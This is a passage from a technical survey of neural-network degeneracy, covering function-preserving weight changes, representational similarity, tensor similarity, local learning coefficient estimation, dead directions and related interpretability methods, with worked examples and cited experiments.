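Part of the disagreement is about what has to be unique. If the weights are known, every precise question about an intervention has one answer, even if other weights compute the same function. The full record of these answers is unique, but it is as long and as hard to understand as the network itself.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding requires compression, and that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person seeking it. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Even methods that seem neutral build in assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, assumes that features are linear and that few are active at once. Similarly, when several ways of splitting a network's weights into parts are equally accurate, a decomposition method has to choose among them by a preference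 such as simplicity.

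## Experiments on networks that compute the same function with different internals

Researchers can test how much a network's internals can vary without changing the function it computes. They change the weights in ways that provably preserve the function and measure how the hidden activations change. In small networks, the activations can change almost without limit unless a further requirement, such as a preference for small weights, constrains them.

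### Measuring internals with a similarity matrix

Many studies summarise a hidden layer by its representational similarity matrix, which neuroscientists use to compare brain recordings with models. Each entry is the inner product of the activation vectors that a pair of inputs produces. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix H, the similarity matrix is HᵀH. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it. To compare two networks, researchers usually compute the correlation between the above-diagonal entries of their matrices.

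The function f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the opening section puts little constraint on this matrix. On the inputs −3, −2, 2 and 3, the two-neuron network has the activations (0, 0), (0, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The similarity of 2 and 3 is therefore 2·3 + 1·2 = 8, and every other pair of inputs has similarity 0. Here are two other networks that compute f:

| Network | Similarity of −3 and −2 | Similarity of 2 and 3 | Correlation with the two-neuron network |
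|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Four neurons, as in the opening section | 20 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Two neurons, plus ReLU(−10x) with output weight 0 | 600 | 8 | −0.19 |

The remaining pairs have similarity 0 in all three networks. In the last network, a neuron that contributes nothing to the output accounts for nearly all of the similarity matrix.

Theiss and colleagues prove that every function-preserving change in their catalogue affects the hidden activations in only three ways, or their reverses: it adds neurons, duplicates them or rescales them. For ReLU networks, the similarity matrix therefore has the form

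HᵀH = Σ γ·f fᵀ + Σ γ·u uᵀ,

where each vector f or u lists one neuron's activations on the chosen inputs and each γ is a positive number. The vectors f belong to essential neurons, which produce the kinks of the function. The vectors u belong to auxiliary neurons, whose kinks cancel or never reach the output, and to neurons with constant activations. Rescaling can give the numbers γ any positive values.

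In the four-neuron network, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) are auxiliary because their kinks at −1 cancel. The dot product of the hidden activations for inputs 2 and 3 is 12, all of it from these two neurons. For −3 and −2 it is 20, of which the essential neurons contribute 18. In the two-neuron network, the essential neurons contribute 8 for 2 and 3 and 0 for −3 and −2. Their kinks are in the same places in both networks, but they are active on opposite sides of them.

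### How far the similarity can move

Theiss and colleagues also study the range of correlations that the equivalent networks can have with a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings. They prove that this range widens with every added neuron until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, but not on the function that the network computes.

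If the number of test inputs is at most the input dimension plus one, the limits are almost always −1 and 1. For any reference, some equivalent network then matches it almost perfectly, and another is almost its exact opposite. For P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare neurons are enough to guarantee this. The guarantee therefore takes many more neurons as the number of inputs grows, from 189 for 20 images to 4,949 for 100.

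Their demonstration uses XOR with inputs (±1, ±1), where the label is 1 if the signs differ. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons, and 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². These networks fell into six types, which form two families. The output depends only on x₂ − x₁ in one family and only on x₁ + x₂ in the other. Both families classify the four training points correctly, but they give opposite labels to (0, 0), so they compute different functions.

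Theiss and colleagues describe the similarity matrices of opposite families as nearly uncorrelated. Calculated from the weights they list, the correlation on the training points is −0.03 for any two types from opposite families whose neurons face the same way. They then took a network from one family, added a neuron from the other with output weight 0, duplicated that neuron and rescaled both copies. This left the function unchanged but moved the similarity matrix close to that of the other family. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether the networks compute the same thing.

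### The equivalent network with the smallest weights

A preference for small weights can remove this freedom. Suppose we choose, among the equivalent networks of a given width, one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Provided that the essential neurons can compute the function without help from auxiliary ones, Theiss and colleagues show that its similarity matrix is

HᵀH = Σ |β|·[t·f⁺f⁺ᵀ + (1 − t)·f⁻f⁻ᵀ],

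with one term for each kink. Here β adds up, over the neurons at that kink, the output weight times the length of the vector (input weight, bias). The vectors f⁺ and f⁻ list the activations of neurons facing either way, with that length set to 1, and t is the share of β that belongs to neurons facing in the f⁺ direction. The auxiliary part has disappeared, and each kink has the same weight in the similarity matrix as in the function.

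For our function f, the smallest weights are approximately (1.41, 0, 1.41) and (0.84, −0.84, −1.19). Their squares sum to 6.83, compared with 8 for the original setting. The four-neuron network's sum cannot go below 12.5, even with the best rescaling of its neurons. The chosen network gives the inputs 2 and 3 a similarity of 13.4 and every other pair 0, however many spare neurons we allow.

The shares t are unique if the kinks' vectors β·(input weight, bias), with (input weight, bias) scaled to length 1, are linearly independent. The tent function ReLU(1 − |x|) fails this condition. It can be computed as

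ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

and reversing all three neurons gives the same function, because the slopes 1, −2 and 1 sum to 0. Both versions have the same smallest sum of squares but different similarity matrices. With six or more neurons, every mixture of the two is equally small, so there is a continuous family of geometries to choose from.

The result also depends on which quantity we minimise. Theiss and colleagues consider minimising the squared activations and output weights instead, which can favour a different matrix or have no solution. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(x − 2) is off on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Its input weight can grow without limit while its output weight shrinks towards 0, so no network attains the minimum. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, but these theorems describe the minimum itself, not how close trained networks come to it.

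### A formula for linear networks

Theiss and colleagues acknowledge that the list of changes to ReLU networks may be incomplete. For networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error. These networks multiply an input by W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiply those by W₂ to get the output.

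Let the columns of X be the training inputs, and let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the smallest linear map that fits the data best. The columns of V are the input directions that matter for the output, the diagonal matrix S contains their strengths, and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions. The optimal weights are

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ,

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺),

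where ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. The terms have these roles:

- Q determines how the relevant input directions appear in the hidden layer. It can be any matrix with linearly independent columns.
- Γ₁Pᵢ carries irrelevant directions, which vary in the training data but don't help to predict the output. Γ₁ is free apart from one condition.
- Γ₂Pᵤ carries directions that never occur in the training data, and Γ₂ is entirely free.
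- Ψ cancels the effect of the irrelevant directions on the output, and the other terms determine it.
- Γ₃ is also free, because it reads only from hidden directions that no training input uses.

On the training data, the hidden activations are therefore

H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX.

Suppose the correct output is x₁ and the data also contain an irrelevant input x₂. A network with hidden activations (x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂) and output weights (1, −1) computes x₁ exactly. The training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the activations (1, 0) and (5, 5), so x₂ dominates the hidden layer although it has no effect on the output.

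The condition on Γ₁ is meant to ensure that the cancellation is possible. Braun and colleagues state it as an inequality between ranks, which is necessary but not sufficient. If x₁ and x₂ produce hidden vectors in the same direction and a third input produces a perpendicular one, the inequality holds, but no output weights can keep x₁ and remove x₂. The condition should be that no nonzero hidden vector can be produced both by a combination of relevant inputs and by a combination of irrelevant ones.

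Requiring something to be small fixes the similarity matrix here too:

| Extra requirement | Hidden activations H | Similarity matrix HᵀH |
|---|---|---|
| None | Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX | Depends on Q and Γ₁ |
| Smallest squared weights | R√S VᵀX | XᵀVSVᵀX |
| Smallest squared activations and output weights | R√N Oᵀ | ONOᵀ |

R can be any matrix with orthonormal columns. It cancels from HᵀH because RᵀR is the identity, so the activations of individual neurons can still vary by rotations and reflections. N and O come from the singular value decomposition of the best predictions for the training examples. The two fixed matrices generally differ, but they are equal if the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The geometry is therefore unique only for a given rule for choosing among the solutions.

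### Random walks, noise and elephants

Braun and colleagues took random walks through the set of solutions for networks with 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. At each step of a walk through the general solutions, they added noise to the weights and then used gradient descent to return to the lowest error. A linear readout fitted to the hidden layer at the start of a walk soon gave large errors, although the network's own output weights kept its error at the minimum.

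They also fitted linear maps that predict one network's activations from another's, a common test of whether two systems process information alike. How well the maps fit depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. In the example above, we can recover x₁ from the activations (x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂), but we cannot recover x₂ from a hidden layer that contains only x₁. Prediction therefore works in only one direction, even though the networks' outputs are identical.

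Input noise affects the loss only through the product W₂W₁, so it doesn't favour a particular geometry. Weight noise does favour some geometries. When the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the loss it adds depends on the network only through the sum of the squared activations and squared output weights. In the example, this sum is 51 + 2 = 53 for the network dominated by x₂, and 2 for the smallest solution. Networks that have to work despite noisy weights should therefore have one of the fixed geometries.

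Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained from eight random initializations on handwritten digits. They made equivalent versions of these networks by rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons with output weight 0. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in these versions than in the originals. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

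They also adjusted one trained network until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the adjustment didn't have to preserve the exact outputs on those images, or the function as a whole. The picture therefore overstates how much hidden activations can change while the function stays the same. Changes that preserved the function exactly also removed the task's structure from the similarity matrix.

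### Comparing functions through their weights

The similarity matrix can miss functional equivalence because it depends on the hidden activations. One can instead compare two networks' functions directly from their weights. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, do this with a score that they call tensor similarity. It works for networks that multiply activations together instead of applying a function such as ReLU. A layer of this kind computes

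D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L, R and D are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and x includes an extra entry that is always 1. Each output is a polynomial of degree 2 in the inputs. An attention layer also qualifies if it replaces softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions, with a product of two sets of scores. It then computes a polynomial of degree 5.

Leaving out the constant entry, a layer with one hidden unit, L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1 computes x₁x₂, and so does the layer with L and R exchanged. Yet the cosine similarity between the two layers' weights, each written as a single vector, is only 1/3. To remove the difference, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write each layer as a table of coefficients, one for each ordered pair of inputs. The first layer's table has a 1 for (x₁, x₂), and the second has a 1 for (x₂, x₁). Averaging over the two orders gives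 each pair 1/2 in both tables, so they agree.

After this averaging, two single-layer networks have the same table exactly when they compute the same polynomial. Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity of the averaged tables. It equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

The table is far too large to write out for a deep network, because each layer doubles the degree and ten layers give a polynomial of degree 1,024. The method avoids this by working through networks A and B one layer at a time:

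1. Start with the identity matrix as G.
2. Compute L_A G L_Bᵀ, R_A G R_Bᵀ, L_A G R_Bᵀ and R_A G L_Bᵀ.
3. Multiply the first two matrices entry by entry, do the same with the last two, and add the results to get E.
4. Replace G with D_A E D_Bᵀ and move to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, add up the diagonal of G. Repeat the procedure for A with itself and B with itself, and divide the result for A and B by the square root of the product of the other two.

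For x₁x₂ and its exchanged copy, the matrices in step 2 are the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 1, so E = 1. Comparing either network with itself also gives E = 1, so the similarity is 1.

For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average only within each layer, because the full average would be intractable. This leaves some differences between equivalent weights, so equivalent networks are no longer guaranteed to score 1. For example, one two-layer network can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ as (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another as (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). Their first layers have no product in common, so G is 0 after the first layer and the final score is 0, although the functions are identical.

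For a single layer, the score has the opposite limitation. Two networks score 1 whenever they compute the same function, no matter how their hidden units divide the computation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want this, because they hold that it should make no difference whether one neuron or many implement a computation. As a test of mechanism, however, the score faces the collapse objection from the previous section, so it is better evidence that two parts of a network can replace each other than that they work in the same way.

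Another version of the score averages the product of the two networks' outputs over normally distributed inputs. It needs no dataset, but it still depends on that choice of distribution. In a test with nine input distributions, the score's correlation with the similarity of the networks' actual outputs exceeded 0.9 for eight. For the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, the correlation was 0.61 because many weights had little effect on the answer.

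### Grokking and a hidden backdoor

Sometimes a network's behaviour on its training data stops changing while its function keeps changing on other inputs. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single multiplicative layer to add two numbers modulo 113 on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

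Accuracy on the training pairs reached its maximum almost immediately, and accuracy on the test pairs jumped to perfect later. Checkpoints from throughout the run fell into three groups of similar networks: initial, memorising and final. The function continued to change after test accuracy was perfect. The waves (Fourier frequencies) that the network used to represent numbers settled only near the end of training, when the loss also stopped falling.

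For the backdoor experiment, they trained a network to read house numbers, then added a black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. For each similarity measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger difference means the measure more clearly separates networks with the backdoor from those without it.

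| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs works best, but only if the trigger is already known. Tensor similarity detects the change without anyone knowing the trigger, and looking at one digit at a time shows which output changed. For the network as a whole, it is only modestly better than comparing weights directly, but these checkpoints come from a single run, so their neurons stay in roughly the same order and ignoring symmetries helps less. The method also needs an earlier version of the network to compare against, and a drop in similarity doesn't identify the trigger.

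A related experiment did compare networks from different random starts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues computed how one network's coefficients changed when it learned the digit 9. Checkpoints of another network resembled this change more after that network learned 9, less after it forgot the digit, and more again after it relearned it.

### Constructed variants and ordinary training

These constructions prove that hidden activations can vary widely while the function stays fixed, but they don't show how often training produces such variants. In the XOR experiment, 171 of the 296 successful networks belonged to two of the six types. The XOR networks also had no spare neurons, so their variety came from different ways of fitting four points and not from extra width. The digit networks of Braun and colleagues, trained from small initial weights, had similarity matrices that reflected the ten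 digits, and the elephants appeared only after a deliberate search.

Studies of recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, differ on how readily training produces different solutions. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks with equal performance could have very different internal solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The new networks then solved the same tasks with different geometry and dynamics. The need for this penalty suggests that standard training on those tasks tends to produce similar solutions.

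As earlier sections explain, the variants also don't make the mechanism of a single network ambiguous when its weights are known. For example, the extra neuron ReLU(−10x) dominates its network's similarity matrix, but anyone with the weights can see that its output weight is 0.

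## Measurements of degeneracy in trained models

The constructions in the previous section show how much a network's weights could vary, but not how much freedom training leaves in a real model's weights. Most attempts to measure that freedom estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is low when many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss. Other researchers look for individual directions in which the weights can vary freely, compare how the network's behavior on different inputs responds to changes in the weights, or try to remove the freedom before they interpret a network.

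### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can directly compute the volume of nearly optimal weights for a network with millions of dimensions. The standard method, which Lau and colleagues introduced, draws random weights near the trained ones and averages the rise in loss. Suppose that a sampler visits each weight setting with probability proportional to e^(−τK), where K is the rise in loss and τ is a number that we choose. If the volume of weights with a rise below ε grows as ε^λ, the settings with a rise close to K fill a volume proportional to K^(λ−1). Averaging K over the sampler's visits then gives

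average K = λ/τ,

so multiplying the average by τ gives λ. With τ = 1,000, for example, an average rise of 0.002 means that λ = 2.

The sampler also has to stay near the trained weights w*. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use the probability

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss on n examples, nβ plays the role of τ, and γ is the strength of a pull towards w*. They sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeats one noisy step. If u is the current displacement from w*, the next one is

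u − (η/2)·[nβ·(gradient of the loss on a small batch) + γu] + √η·(random noise).

The step size η controls both the movement down the gradient and the noise. The LLC estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss along the chain and the loss at w*.

The settings affect the estimate even if the sampler works perfectly. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimate is

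½·Σ nβμᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ),

whereas the true coefficient is half the number of nonzero curvatures. With nβ = 636 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 10 contributes 0.49, one with curvature 1 contributes 0.43, and one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.03. The ratio γ/nβ, here about 0.16, therefore decides how steep a direction must be to count as constrained. It has much the same role as the tolerance ε in the finite-tolerance coefficient λ(ε).

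### Settings that bias the estimate

Researchers choose very different values for these settings. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300. A pull that strong keeps the typical movement of each weight below 1/√50,000 ≈ 0.0045, while γ = 100, the standard value in one widely used software library, allows movements of up to about 0.1. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the distance the sampler may travel as a choice of scale, so estimates at different distances may describe different features of the same loss.

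The main ways to get a misleading number are:

- **The pull.** *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained model many times and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the result. Its advice is to compare estimates only if the sampler's settings are the same.
- **The step size.** Large steps make the sampler inaccurate or unstable. Very small ones can leave it stuck near w*, with an estimate close to 0.
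- **The part of the chain that enters the average.** The loss usually rises as the sampler moves away from w*, so including the early steps lowers the estimate.
- **The starting point.** The method assumes that w* is a minimum. Suppose that the loss is ½(u − 0.1)², so that the minimum lies 0.1 away from the start. With nβ = γ = 100, the estimate is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, although no LLC can be negative.

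Researchers can check LLC estimates on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, because the exact LLCs of these networks are known. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on such networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed down its settings by matching the known LLC of a small linear network. A method that is accurate on linear networks may still be inaccurate on a transformer, whose true LLC is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of their estimates, such as which of two attention heads has the higher LLC, more than the values.

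In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun tested the sampler on Pythia-1B, a transformer language model with about a billion weights, using the task of predicting closing brackets. They defined a region of weight space where the model's predictions hardly change, and checked whether the sampler stayed there. They ran two chains for each of 24 combinations of a training checkpoint and a part of the model. The table gives median movements relative to the typical size of a weight, and the average loss when they sampled the whole model at the end of training. The unmodified model's loss was 1.38.

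| Pull γ | Step size η | Movement | Chains that ended in the region | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 to 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With the weakest pull, the noise degraded the model until its average loss was close to 10.8, the loss from assigning equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary. With γ = 100 and small steps, the gradient trained the model further on the test examples, so the loss fell below its starting value. The LLC estimates at γ = 100 were negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions.

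Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping each weight within about 5% of its typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. The loss gradient then has almost no influence on the sampler, which draws random weights around w*. They conclude that researchers should restrict the samples to the region directly instead of tuning the chain until it stays inside.

These are failures of the measurement. An estimate from weights that produce near-random predictions gives little information about how many ways the trained model's behaviour can be implemented, and none about whether the model's mechanism is ambiguous.

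### The LLC of a single attention head

One can also estimate the LLC of one part of a network by holding the other weights fixed. Wang and colleagues did this for each attention head of a two-layer, attention-only transformer they had trained on text. They sorted the heads by behaviour. Some attend mostly to the previous token (a word or piece of a word) and some to the current one. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Wang and colleagues called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mainly harms the prediction of common token sequences.

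Heads of the same type had similar LLC curves over training. In the second layer, heads with simple functions, such as induction or matching brackets, tended to end with low LLCs, while heads that had memorised more sequences had higher ones.

A head can therefore have a low LLC and still have a clear role. An induction head's function is simple, and many settings of its weights perform it equally well. The free changes of basis inside a head can't explain the differences in LLC between heads, because heads of equal size have equally many of them. The LLC seems to reflect how tightly a head's function constrains its weights.

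The LLC also does not identify what a head does. Two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters.

A part can even have an LLC of 0 and still matter, if another part can replace it. Ji and colleagues give the example f(a, b) = a + b − ab at a = b = 1, where the output is 1. Changing a alone gives f = a + 1 − a = 1, so a appears to be free, and the same is true of b. Setting both to 0 drops the output to 0. Writing a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v gives f = 1 − uv, so the squared error is u²v² and the LLC for the pair is 1/2. The mechanism is definite, but finding it requires examining a and b together.

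### Comparing the LLC with a known circuit

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the LLC is higher for the parts of a model that matter most to a computation. They first identified a circuit in Pythia-1B using interventions alone, without looking at the geometry of the loss. The task was to complete strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ). Of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the blocks of neurons between attention layers), they assigned 26 to the circuit:

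1. The MLP and all eight heads in the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads keep track of which brackets are open.
3. Five heads find the type of bracket that has to close next.
4. One MLP turns that type into a closing bracket.
5. Three MLPs shape the final prediction.

To test the second stage, they removed the part of the activations that encodes the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed random parts of the same size.

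At the end of training, they estimated the LLC of each of the 144 parts and measured how much the model's predictions changed when they set that part's output to zero. For the LLC estimates, they kept weight movements small and used a behavioural loss, the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions. The rank correlation between the LLC and the effect of removal was 0.64 over all parts, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

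In this test, the LLC gave almost no information beyond plain curvature. Its rank correlation with the total curvature, the sum of the second derivatives over all of a part's weights, was 0.997. Ji and colleagues also measured how far the loss departs from a quadratic. Within the region where predictions hardly change, the departure made up a median of 0.032% of the estimate, even at a high inverse temperature. The departure was noticeable in the earlier samples that had left the region, but it didn't indicate which parts mattered for the task. In principle, singular learning theory has the advantage of accounting for directions in which the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic, but this made no practical difference here.

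At higher inverse temperatures, the estimate becomes a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold. Each tenfold reduction in the threshold made the count about four times larger, and the count never levelled off. Pythia-1B therefore has no natural dividing line between constrained and free directions, so the number of "effective parameters" in any of its parts depends on the threshold we choose.

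Such a count also doesn't measure importance. Suppose a weight θ, trained to the value 1, produces the output sθ. The LLC is 1/2 for every positive s, but setting θ to 0 changes the output by s, which can be tiny or huge. This may explain a result from the 154 checkpoints that Ji and colleagues examined. As the effect of removing a part changed, the count of constrained directions tended to change with it for parts outside the circuit (median correlation 0.47) but hardly at all for parts of the circuit (0.09). Circuit parts seem to gain importance by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained.

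Changes in total curvature tracked changes in the effect of removing a part better, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Comparing each part's curvature with the median effect of removing any part, instead of the effect of removing that part, still gave a correlation of 0.50.

The estimates also depended on the choice of coordinates, as they can at any finite tolerance. In the main test, Ji and colleagues scaled each random movement to the typical size of the weights being moved. When they moved all weights by the same small amount, the estimates' correlation with the effect of removal rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the synthetic brackets and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text.

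Measuring each of the eight first-layer heads separately is misleading, because removing all eight together harmed the model far more than expected from their separate effects. Changes in the sum of the heads' curvatures tracked changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but not changes in their joint effect (0.03).

None of these results shows that the bracket mechanism is ambiguous, since the circuit came from interventions on the actual weights. The geometry roughly indicated which parts matter, but it couldn't have revealed the five stages.

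### Dead directions and their order

An LLC estimate summarizes many directions in a single number, so it doesn't show which of them are free. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) examines individual directions at a fixed checkpoint, without a random sampler. A direction is dead if the behavioural loss has zero curvature along it. If the loss grows as t^(2k) with step length t, Shirodkar calls k the order of the direction.

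To find the order k of a direction, we move a distance t along it and measure how fast the curvature grows. If the loss is t²ᵏ, a graph of log curvature against log t has slope 2(k − 1). For example, a loss of t⁴ has curvature 12t², so the slope is 2 and k = 2. Restricted to that line, the loss has a learning coefficient of 1/(2k).

| Direction | Growth of the loss | Order k | Coefficient along the line |
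|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU neuron whose input and output weights are all 0, moving both | t⁴ | 2 | 1/4 |
| The same for squared ReLU | t⁶ | 3 | 1/6 |
| Collapsed direction through a five-layer linear network | t¹⁰ | 5 | 1/10 |
| Symmetry of the architecture | None | None | 0 |

Shirodkar classifies dead directions by the table's main distinction. Finite orders occur at points where part of a network has collapsed, and the architecture determines their value. In a transformer block with GELU neurons, the method measured an order of 1.95, close to the predicted 2. A scan along a single weight gave 1.26, because the dead direction combined several weights.

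Symmetries, by contrast, have no order, because the loss doesn't change along them at all. A vision transformer that Shirodkar fine-tuned had dead directions of this kind, and one source was LayerNorm. LayerNorm makes the coordinates x₁, x₂, … of a vector sum to 0, and then multiplies each by a gain gᵢ. Suppose that we add c/gᵢ to each input weight of a neuron that reads the result. Its preactivation changes by

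Σ (c/gᵢ)·gᵢxᵢ = c·Σ xᵢ = 0.

We can choose c freely for every neuron that reads from this LayerNorm. If LayerNorm also adds a learned bias to each coordinate, changing c shifts the neuron's input by a constant, which the neuron's own bias can absorb. Changing c doesn't affect the mechanism, but the angle between a neuron's input weights and a feature's direction depends on c. Comparing the two can therefore be misleading unless we first remove the component of the weights along (1/g₁, 1/g₂, …).

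Slopes alone can't always distinguish a symmetry from a collapse. Rescaling a ReLU neuron preserves the function only along a curve. As in the opening section, a straight step of size t tangent to that curve changes the neuron's slope in proportion to t². The squared error therefore grows as t⁴, which looks like a dead direction of order 2. Shirodkar uses both the size of the curvature and its growth to tell such cases apart.

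Orders along single lines also don't simply add up to the LLC. The earlier network f(x) = a·b·x has an LLC of 1/2, but its order along the diagonal a = b is 2, which gives only 1/4. Calculating the total requires knowing how the sets of optimal weights cross, and Shirodkar does this only where those sets can be listed. The method also needs a fully formed dead direction, and standard optimisers may leave the collapsed part of a deep network too diffuse to have a clear order. Sampling still gives an overall estimate in such cases, but it needs tuning for each model and can't attribute the result to particular weights.

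Along both kinds of dead direction, the weights can change without changing the network's function. A collapsed neuron computes nothing, so the freedom in its weights creates no uncertainty about what the remaining neurons do.

### Comparing inputs across the low-loss region

The sampled weights can also be used to study how the network groups its inputs. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) record the loss on each input for every weight setting the sampler visits. The loss kernel for two inputs is the covariance of their losses across these settings. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the inputs probably depend on the same weights.

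Suppose that random changes u and v to two weights are independent and equally large, and that the losses on three inputs are u², v² and (u + v)². The first two losses are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the third.

Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance between two tasks is 0 if the network handles them with separate sets of weights. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer to do addition and division modulo 97 and computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs. The covariances between the two tasks were close to 0, and those within a task were much larger. A map of the inputs showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for divisions of 0, where the answer is always 0. In the image classifier Inception-v1, the kernel grouped 10,000 photographs by category, separating animals from objects and, within the animals, dogs from birds.

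Two tasks can share weights even if the covariance of their losses is 0. For example, if the losses on two inputs are (u + v)² and (u − v)², each loss depends on both weights, but their covariance is 0 because u + v and u − v are independent. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the arithmetic network's mechanism well enough to confirm that it has separate parts for the two tasks.

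The kernel is meant to address degeneracy, because properties of one weight setting may be accidental. But the sampler's pull towards w* still depends on the coordinates. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x) with input and output weights (1, 1), and a copy with (2, 0.5). The two neurons are equivalent, but equal random changes to both weights alter the copy's output with 4.25/2 ≈ 2.1 times the variance. The kernel can therefore differ between equivalent networks unless the loss rather than the pull determines where the sampler goes. It is evidence about which inputs share weights in one network, but doesn't show that the network has more than one mechanism.

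### Removing the freedom before interpreting

If free directions obscure a mechanism, one could remove them first and interpret what is left. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proposed doing this with a new set of coordinates for the activations, the Interaction Basis. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that is cheaper to compute. It transforms each chosen layer, working back from the output:

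1. Find the directions in which the activations vary over the data, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the others to have equal variance.
2. Calculate how strongly each remaining direction affects the features already chosen for the next layer, using the first derivatives on every input.
3. Rotate the coordinates to line up with the strongest effects, drop directions with almost no effect, and scale each of the others by its strength.

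In the earlier example of dependent activations, h₃ = h₁ + h₂, and a neuron has the weights (2 + t, 2 + t, −t) on the three activations. Suppose this is the next layer's only neuron, and h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated and equally variable. The activations never vary along (1, 1, −1), so the first step drops that direction. The neuron's output doesn't depend on h₁ − h₂, so the third step drops that too. Only the feature h₁ + h₂ remains, and the neuron's response to it doesn't depend on t.

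The procedure also removes the freedom to change the basis of the activations. Any invertible change of basis becomes a rotation once the first step has equalised the variances, and the third step undoes the rotation. So the procedure returns the same features, up to sign, as long as all the effects differ in strength, although the cut-off for "almost no variance" can still depend on the original basis. This uniqueness comes from the rule for choosing coordinates, and it doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones that explain the network.

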